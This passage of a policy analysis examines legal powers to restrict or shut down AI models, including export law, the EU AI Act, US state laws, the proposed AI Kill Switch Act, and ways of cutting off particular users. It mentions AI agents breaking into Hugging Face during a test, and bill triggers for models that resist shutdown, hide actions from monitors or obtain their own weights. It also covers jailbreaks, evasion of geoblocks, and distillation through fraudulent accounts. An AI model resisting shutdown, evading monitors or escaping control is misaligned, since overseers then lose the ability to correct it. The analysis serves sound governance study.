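The Treasury Department administers sanctions under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA covers many kinds of dealings with foreigners, so the government wouldn't have to prove that anyone exported anything. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already ban certain cloud-based services.

According to the Harvard Law Review, however, this route is on weaker legal ground than export law. The most relevant emergency order, Executive Order 13873, concerns threats from foreign technology coming into the United States. It asks officials to identify particular foreign adversaries, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket ban that includes Canada and Japan. Treasury also has no close equivalent to the is-informed letter.

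The Berman Amendment also limits IEEPA by stopping the government from using it to restrict "informational materials". This protects the free exchange of information, even with hostile countries. A model's answers are arguably informational, and an Anthropic customer has already made this argument in court. But Treasury's exemption covers materials that already exist, and a model produces an answer only after somebody asks for it.

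Section 4817, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, bars Commerce from controlling any technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the Berman Amendment. This conflicts with the Harvard Law Review's description of the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack. Commerce could avoid the limit by relying only on the military-intelligence rule, but that rule fits the order less well than section 4817 does.

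### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau didn't consider cloud services to be exports, and that the bill would let it regulate remote access alongside exports and other transfers. The bill's main target was Chinese companies that rent data-centre access to advanced chips they could not legally buy.

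The *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the U.S. House of Representatives, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network, including the internet or a cloud service. The Commerce Department could regulate that access where use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). If a model counts as an item, the definition would cover a user in Toronto. The Senate version is narrower and covers cloud infrastructure. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calls its definition too narrow even for chips. The Senate version might not reach a company that sells a model's outputs.

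Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought Commerce needed new authority, and that the June letter was written as if Commerce already had it. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because one chamber's vote isn't law, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the Senate sponsors wrote cautiously that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access. The Bureau's old opinions are stronger evidence, because they are Commerce's own reading of its powers. The bill mainly shows that hardly anyone in Washington had considered a different reading.

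The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). If the House's version becomes law, it will largely remove the most serious legal objection to another order like June's, but not the mismatch between a rule about military intelligence and a ban on all foreigners.

### Questions from Congress, and the rules since

On 18 June, four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions that covered most of these weak points. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked him to name every legal authority he was relying on and to explain the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence use. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that section 4817 requires, though they cited the wrong paragraph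 for this requirement. They also asked who in the administration decided whether access could return, and whether other developers would get similar letters.

One question was whether only Anthropic's models had the worrying ability. Hoefer explains that this matters for more than fairness, because a government can restrict a model either for adding to what adversaries can already do or for having a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The second approach is easier to administer and would cover nearly every leading model. The 2018 Act is closer to the first, since it states that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when foreigners can easily get the item elsewhere. Anthropic found in tests that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could do what had alarmed Amazon. If that is right, the order did little to serve the Act's purposes, though a court might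 be reluctant to overrule officials on such a judgement.

The members wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. His letter that day exempted "deemed exports and reexports", as Reddie quotes it, so it still rested on the legal theory that using the model could be an export.

According to S&P Global, Kessler, the Bureau's head, told a House committee in July that assessing models was the job of CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, and that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies, without rules that applied equally to everyone.

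In November the Bureau published a rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Because the rule regulates the physical shipment of chips, the Bureau did not need to declare that using a distant computer is itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

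That is hard to reconcile with the June letter. If remote use of a model is an export, remote use of a chip would seem to be one too, and Commerce could have said so if it were confident in that reading. Instead, it chose an approach that works even if the cloud opinions are correct. The rule also deleted the only entry for model weights from the control list, so an order against another model would again require a letter or a new rule.

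The courts had little time to settle the matter, because a customer sued on 23 June and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A developer that gets such a letter in future will have to decide within hours whether to obey an order that may be unlawful or risk criminal penalties by ignoring it, so even a strong legal argument won't help it much.

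## Rules written for restricting or shutting down a model

A law written for AI models can specify in advance much that the June letter left open: who may order a recall, what has to go wrong first, which measures are available, who can review the decision, and what anyone owes those who depend on the model. The European Union has a law that covers most of these points. In the United States, as of early December 2026, a few states require safety paperwork and incident reports, but powers to order a recall exist only in bills, drafts and recommendations.

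### The EU's two recall powers

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before the Commission requests measures to reduce a risk, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models). Oddly, this condition doesn't apply to recalls, for which the text requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would surely argue that a recall must require at least as much evidence as a measure to reduce risk, and it would probably win under the EU's general principle of proportionality,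 but the drafters left that for a court to decide.

The procedure is much gentler than the one Anthropic says it faced in June, when it got a phone call and 90 minutes. The Commission's AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Otherwise, the provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond, unless the problem is too urgent to wait. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

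The Act let the Commission start enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the order against Fable 5. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to relax parts of the Act, but it sought to delay the rules for high-risk systems, not this power. The Commission doesn't appear to have demanded a recall so far, and any requests it has made have probably been milder.

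Article 79 covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, and gives the decision to national authorities. Suppose a regulator in Spain suspects that a program for sorting hospital patients is dangerous. It evaluates the program, and if it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does nothing, the regulator can ban or restrict the program in Spain itself. The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, and if none does, the measure stands. (Data protection authorities have blocked chatbots under a different law.)

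Article 79 is more targeted than Article 93 because it can remove one application and leave the underlying model running for everyone else. But it depends on a breach, so any delay to the rules for high-risk systems weakens it by leaving fewer rules for a dangerous system to break.

Neither article requires the authority to weigh what users would lose. A company could raise those losses at its hearing, and the principle of proportionality gives that argument some legal force. But a hospital that depends on the sorting program has no formal role in the procedure.

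### The Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, or soon will, the developer must bring the risk back down, and the measures in the Code include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

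The Code is the closest Europe has to an everyday recall rule, because the developer is supposed to act before the Commission has to. Its weakness is that the developer also sets the threshold for acting. Anthropic regarded the jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor, and on that view the Code would have required very little.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report certain critical safety incidents to the state (Mills, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared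 with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

None of the three appears to let the state order a recall, and none requires developers to be able to carry one out. Mills notes that, as of September 2026, a requirement to build an independently testable shutoff had "no equivalent anywhere in US law".

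These laws still matter to recalls. Incident reports help a state tell a minor flaw from a grave one, a distinction the two sides could not agree on in June. SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. If a developer promises in its framework to pull a dangerous model, the state can fine it for breaking that promise. The fine is small for a company that earns more than $500 million a year, though the embarrassment might hurt it more.

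### What developers promise in writing

Few frameworks contain an enforceable promise to restrict or shut down a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its October 2024 version, had one of the clearest promises. If a deployed model needed stronger safeguards and stopgap measures couldn't reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would replace it with a less capable model until the safeguards were ready. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and loosened several of its firm commitments, so the 2024 wording is a useful example of a clear promise but may not reflect what binds Anthropic now.

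xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists a temporary full shutdown among the steps the company might take if leaving a system on would make a catastrophe materially more likely. The shutdown would last until xAI had a more targeted response. That is a sensible order of events, but "might" leaves the company free to do nothing.

Other written commitments are more limited. After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI made a promise that covers only launches. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale does not go as far as switching a model off.

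In all of these, the developer judges whether the condition has been met, and it loses money if it has. The developer also knows the model better than anyone else. A rule that relies on developers alone depends on their willingness to act on bad news, and most of the American proposals try to provide for developers who won't.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and presents the bill as a response to both incidents.

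#### Who has to comply, and with what

The bill applies to an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others through an API or a hosted service, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

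The revenue test could exempt new models. If "such technology" in the bill means the particular model, each new model is exempt until the January after it has earned $500 million in one year. That would have exempted Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, three days before the government acted. Congress presumably means a developer's whole AI business, but the text is unclear. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

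Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to issue rules requiring each company to keep the ability to stop its model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider including a graduated scheme that matches the response to the danger. The milder steps include slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

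That last measure is rare in rules of this kind because it addresses the effects on those who depend on the model as part of the shutdown. DHS must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But both duties apply when DHS writes the rules. When it issues an order, the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident, not to the harm the order does.

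#### When DHS could give an order

DHS could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and only if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
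- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal nobody gave it, changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill may therefore not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside an OpenAI test. The model was also one that OpenAI had not released, and the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. The bill's sponsors could reply that red-teaming has to take place "in a controlled environment", and an environment that agents have broken out of is not controlled. That reply addresses the testing exemption but not the fact that the model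 was unreleased.

The bill also fits the June case poorly. Fable 5 didn't resist a shutdown or hide anything, and nobody died. Most people would call writing exploits for a stranger misuse rather than loss of control, though one could stretch the fourth kind of incident to cover it because Anthropic didn't give the model that goal. Amazon also found the flaw by testing. On a fair reading, the bill would not have let DHS act in either of the incidents the sponsors cite.

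Some of the bill's supporters seem to read it more broadly than it is written. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it in the sponsors' announcement for letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The graduated scheme does apply when there is a credible risk, but the government can give emergency orders only after an incident has happened.

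#### Appeals and penalties

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, and DHS would have five days to reply. If DHS didn't reply, the request would be denied. The order would stay in force while DHS reconsidered it. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

If this procedure had applied to the letter of 12 June, Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening to file its petition, and an answer would have been due by Friday, 19 June. Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June and Fable 5 on 1 July. A deadline might have brought the models back a week or more sooner, or it might have produced a quick refusal. Either way, the company would have had a clear route to a judge, and DHS would have had to report its reasons to Congress.

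The bill would require the developer to tell customers, as far as practicable, about an order and how it may affect them, but only the developer could appeal. A hospital whose software had stopped working would have to rely on the developer to do so. The bill also sets no standard for ending an order once the developer has fixed the fault.

Ordinary violations could cost $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, ignoring an order for the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline would have cost $360 million. A leading developer could pay that, so the provision letting the Attorney General sue for "appropriate relief", such as a court order to comply, may matter more than the fines.

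In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce it again, this time as a member of the Democratic leadership in a House his party controls.

### Bills that would block a release

Most other federal proposals focus on the period before a model is released. In September 2026, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much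 power the government should have.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. ARI (2026), which Carson heads, and many other organisations opposed this in a letter to the Senate on 16 September, asking for binding government standards and for states to keep the right to go further. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

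*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer bills: the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR goes furthest and would require approval before any release, which Hashim and colleagues regard as close to the Trump administration's current practice.

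Blocking a model's release harms users less than other forms of control, because nobody depends on the model yet, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. But people will discover some dangers only after release, as Amazon did with Fable 5, when a power that ends at launch no longer applies. A licence is a better basis for a recall, since an authority that grants one can usually revoke it. A good licensing law would specify what evidence justifies revoking a licence, how quickly the authority can act, and what happens to customers.

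### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has written its own bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

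The draft's design appears to respond to the events of June. A judge probably would not have found an imminent catastrophe in what Amazon reported, so under the draft Fable 5 would almost certainly have stayed on.

That would have been the right result on the published evidence, but the test is too strict for a worse case. If officials had proved that the bypass gave anyone the full abilities of Mythos 5, the danger would have been grave, but they might not have known whether an attacker would use it that night or in three months. "Imminent" suits a known plot better than a dangerous ability open to everyone. A test of likely and severe harm, with a judge available the same day, would keep the protection Anthropic wants without making the government wait for an attack.

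### California's shutdown plan

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill containing a shutdown requirement in 2024. Two years later, after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, he revived the idea in an executive order, as Kuang reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order, N-9-26 of 18 September, asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

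Their recommendations came out on 18 November and are summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's life, and be able to cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

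In *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Johnson (2026) explains that the state would be a backstop, with power to act when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This is a good principle because the developer usually understands the fault best, but the law would need to define refusal carefully. In June the two sides disputed whether Anthropic had refused to fix anything. A law could avoid that dispute by requiring the state to put its evidence and its demand in writing before the company's deadline begins.

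Mills raises what engineers call the graceful shutdown problem, which is how to bring a system to a safe halt while preserving the records that investigators need. This is much harder for agents in the middle of a task than for a hosted chatbot, so the test of a company's shutdown protocol should include some agents.

California has not yet enacted any of this. On 23 November, Newsom said he would love to call a special session of the legislature, but added, "I need a partner" (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU,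 *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

### How the designs compare

| Rule | Who decides | Trigger | Measures | Review | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 93 (law) | European Commission | Broken duties or systemic risk; for a recall, only "necessary and appropriate" | From compliance to recall | Hearing first unless urgent, then EU courts | No specific duty |
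| EU Article 79 (law) | National authorities | A risky system that breaks the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Hearing, objections from other states, courts | No specific duty |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | Risk above the developer's own limit | From safeguards to recall | AI Office oversight | No specific duty |
| State laws (California's in force, New York's and Illinois's from January 2027) | Developer | Its own framework | Reports and published plans; no recall order | Fines if it breaks its word | No specific duty |
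| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | DHS | A covered incident has occurred | From slowing to shutdown | Petition within 48 hours, then appeals court | Notice to users; backups considered in the rules |
| Senate draft (stalled) | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Blocked release | Federal court | No text published |
| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Blocked model | Comes before the decision | A judge could weigh their losses |
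| California's plan (bills introduced) | The state, if the developer refuses to act | Emergency | Immediate shutdown | For legislators to settle | For legislators to settle |

Each of these rules has a serious weakness, though not always one that makes the rule unworkable. The EU's procedure could take weeks, even during an attack. The exception for urgent cases solves much of this problem, and in ordinary cases the delay gives people who depend on the model time to prepare.

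June went badly largely because officials and the developer couldn't agree on the facts. The state laws require reports and audits, which are an inexpensive way to establish facts before they are urgently needed. People who want the government to be able to act will still find these laws too weak, because publishing a framework doesn't stop a model.

Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS would have to wait for an incident before acting. It couldn't change this by rule, because its power to update definitions doesn't extend to incidents. An incident need not involve harm, since a model that hides its actions from a monitor would qualify, but jailbreaks are left out. Congress could add them by letting DHS act on a credible risk of grave harm, a phrase close to one already in the bill, and requiring more evidence for more severe measures.

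A developer can argue that the bills that block releases would keep useful models from defenders during months of government testing, while foreign competitors carried on. A deadline for the regulator's decision would limit that delay. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, could leave a dangerous model running while lawyers prepare their case. American courts sometimes grant emergency orders within hours, but they need evidence, and the government would have to build the capacity to produce it.

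If California orders a San Francisco company to shut down a model under its plan, the model may also become unavailable to a bank in Ohio or a hospital in France, neither of which has a vote in California. The state can argue that several leading developers are based there and that nobody else in the country has a legal power made for this purpose. That argument will weaken if Congress passes its own law. Until then, California could reduce the harm by limiting its order to the dangerous function or the dangerous users whenever the developer can separate them from the rest.

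## Cutting off some users and not others

A developer can recall a model for some users only, but how well this works depends on whether it selects them by location, nationality, organisation or what they ask the model to do. These four criteria are easy to confuse.

Whether an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle can ask Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet for her employer, an American bank, depends on the type of restriction. She keeps access under a block on foreign locations but loses it under a ban on foreign nationals. If access is limited to a list of approved organisations, she can use the model if the bank is on it. A filter on dangerous requests doesn't affect her spreadsheet request.

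The table sets out how each test works and goes wrong. The times are rough estimates, based on the events of 2026 where possible.

| Test | Signal | Who loses access by mistake | Who keeps it by mistake | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, bank card, phone number | Staff whose company routes its traffic through another country | Anyone who hides their location or uses a reseller | Hours, if the developer already blocks some countries |
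| Nationality | Passport or other identity document | Citizens and lawful residents without the right papers | Anyone using another person's verified account | Probably months for a large public service |
| Organisation | Contract, company login, ownership records | Honest organisations that nobody has vetted | Dishonest staff, or a firm with hidden ties | Days or weeks if the vetting is already done |
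| Use | Classifiers that check requests and answers | People whose harmless requests look suspicious | Anyone who can disguise a harmful request | Weeks to close a known gap, longer from scratch |

### Where the user is

Every request to a hosted model carries an internet address, and commercial databases match most addresses to a country. A developer can also check which country the user's bank card or phone number is from. Anthropic already refused to serve China, so it could presumably have blocked everywhere outside the United States on the evening of 12 June.

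That would not have complied with the order. The letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, because export law can treat a release to a foreigner in Seattle as an export. And because it covered exports to every country, an American on holiday in France was arguably barred too. The only people Anthropic could clearly keep serving were citizens and lawful residents inside the country. An internet address can suggest that someone is inside the country, but not that they are a citizen.

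Still, a location block would have removed a great many of the barred users within hours. Commerce could have required one that night and given Anthropic a few weeks to deal with foreigners inside the country, and American businesses would have kept Fable 5 in the meantime. However, any foreign attacker with a VPN, a service that relays traffic through a computer somewhere else, would also have kept access. That is a serious objection to a location block if the flaw was as bad as officials thought, but not if it was as minor as the published evidence suggests.

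### Countries that have blocked a chatbot

Location is usually the right test for whom to cut off when a government only wants to control what happens on its own territory. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets an authority limit or ban data processing. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI didn't need to know who was Italian, because the block applied to foreigners in Italy and not to Italians abroad.

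The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, including a notice explaining how it trained on people's data, a way to object, and an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (2023). OpenAI therefore had a written list of what it had to do and by when within twelve days of the order, whereas no such list became public in June 2026.

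Italy may find such a block harder to repeat. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine that the authority had imposed on OpenAI after the block, finding that Italy had no jurisdiction over the company, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The ruling concerned the fine, not the block, and the GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. But any company facing a similar order would surely cite the ruling.

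The same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, two days after sending questions to the companies behind it. The companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. That left little to negotiate and, unlike OpenAI's case, this one did not end in a quick settlement.

South Korea's privacy regulator took a milder approach. On its recommendation, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025, but people who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. Blocking only new users makes sense when the concern is that a company might collect data from more people. It would not stop attackers from jailbreaking a model, because they may already have accounts.

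Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, on 10 and 11 January 2026, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both governments used their powers over unlawful online content, which they can enforce through internet providers without the developer's help. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after promises of better safeguards. Such a block stops people from reaching the chatbot's own addresses, but may miss an application that sends requests to the same model from a server abroad.

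### How people get round a block

Early users of ChatGPT needed both an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether this requirement kept out scientists in places such as China and Russia. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's style, including overused words such as "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. By August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI prohibited it.

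Scientists in those countries may need more help with English, and might have used ChatGPT even more without the block. To address this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use in the restricted ones. The block may still have had some effect, since the countries differ in other ways and more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China. But the finding shows that the two checks failed to keep out many people with a strong motive and some technical skill, which most attackers also have.

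People who can't open an account can often buy access from someone who has one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market in "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models at a discount and ignore the developers' regional limits. As the title suggests, buyers don't always get the model they pay for.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they wanted as training material for their own models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary individually.

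These are only the accounts that Anthropic caught. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those accounts are among the 24,000. A new account replaced each one that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model partway through MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

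A group this well organised could probably use false accounts to get back into a partly recalled model within days. Switching the model off for everybody prevents this. Good evidence that a capable attacker is using a model to do grave harm is a strong reason for the developer to accept the losses of a total recall, at least until it finds a narrower measure that works.

### What passport the user holds

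Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, two months before the order, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the procedure. The user shows a physical photo ID to a camera and may also have to take a live selfie. The company Persona runs the check, which usually takes less than five minutes.

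Anthropic asked for documents only in certain cases, and extending the check to everyone would have been an enormous job, even at five minutes per person. If 100 million people took it and 1% failed because of a blurry photo or an expired card, a million people would have to try again or get help from staff. According to Mayer Brown's summary, Anthropic said on 12 June that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and this is entirely believable.

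Even a completed check might not have shown whether a user had to be cut off. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which American states also issue to foreigners. A foreign passport wouldn't have been enough either, because the letter exempted lawful residents. A French citizen with permanent US residence would have had to show proof of residence as well. Many Americans have no passport, and a birth certificate has no photo to compare with the user's face.

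The check is harder still when the customer is a company. Anthropic can identify a bank that pays for its API but has no direct way of knowing which of the bank's employees typed a question. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could access the models, including through automated tools. That can be difficult even for the company. For example, if an AI agent works overnight for a team of six, two of them foreign, it may be unclear whose nationality counts.

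Some employers already keep records of their employees' nationalities. American defence contractors, for example, do so because they have to control which foreign employees see military technology. Anthropic could have asked such companies to certify who would use the model and perhaps reconnected them within days. It would have needed the government to agree that a certificate was enough, since Anthropic was the one facing criminal penalties.

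### The approved list

The list of 26 June, which restored Mythos 5 to selected US organisations and their foreign employees, was simpler to apply. Anthropic only had to connect the listed organisations, and nobody had to check employees' passports.

The list was practical because Mythos 5 had few users, and Anthropic already knew them through Project Glasswing. The administration had also approved 111 Glasswing organisations earlier in the year. Vetting that many organisations from scratch would probably have taken much longer than two weeks, and no government could vet the hundreds of millions of people who used Fable 5.

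The list left out some of Glasswing's American members and every foreign company and government, including those of allied countries. As a result, a Canadian working for a listed company could use Mythos 5 again, while an American working for an unlisted partner could not, even though the order of 12 June had never barred Americans in the United States.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that limits on foreign access shut out other countries' AI safety institutes, and argues that this weakens the evidence about what the models can do. The UK's institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before the model launched, so the institute would have been a good outside tester of the repair.

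A list of approved organisations can also include the wrong one, as officials feared Anthropic's had with the South Korean telecoms firm, and an approved company may have a dishonest employee. But Anthropic then knows which company to call, and the company knows who was logged in, which is much more than anyone learns by banning a reseller's false account.

The biggest weakness of the June list was that outsiders could not tell how officials had drawn it up. "No one knows how these companies are picked," said John Coleman, of the free speech group FIRE, in a report carried by Hiru News. Officials may also decide for reasons unrelated to an applicant's trustworthiness. Earlier in 2026 the White House had rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, partly because it worried that extra users would leave the government with less computing power, according to The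 Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. A government may have a case for priority in a shortage, but it should make that case openly instead of presenting the shortage as a security risk. Published criteria and a way to apply would fix much of this without slowing down an emergency response.

### What the user asks for

Screening what people ask for targets the danger most directly. Fable 5's classifiers block harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which defenders and attackers both need to do. They also block a safety margin of probably harmless requests, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only those. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

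This takes skilled people. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards, and the repair in June still took more than two weeks.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In the copying campaigns, Anthropic found prompts like "You are an expert data analyst", followed by ordinary instructions about evidence and reasoning. Anybody might send one such prompt, but when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, somebody is probably training a model. A developer has to keep records to spot such patterns, and Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, a change that it said "carries real costs for us with customers".

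A classifier can't determine from a question about a vulnerability whether the user owns the system or wants to break into it. Vetting the user's organisation helps with that, so classifiers and vetting work best together. Anthropic was already using both, with a filtered model for the public and a less restricted one for vetted defenders. The order replaced this arrangement with a nationality test, which is a much worse guide to danger. An American criminal who had learnt the jailbreak could legally have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. The government could answer that American courts can reach the criminal but not a Russian intelligence officer. That is a good reason to worry more about the officer, but it doesn't justify treating the hospital the same way.

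### What better sorting would cost

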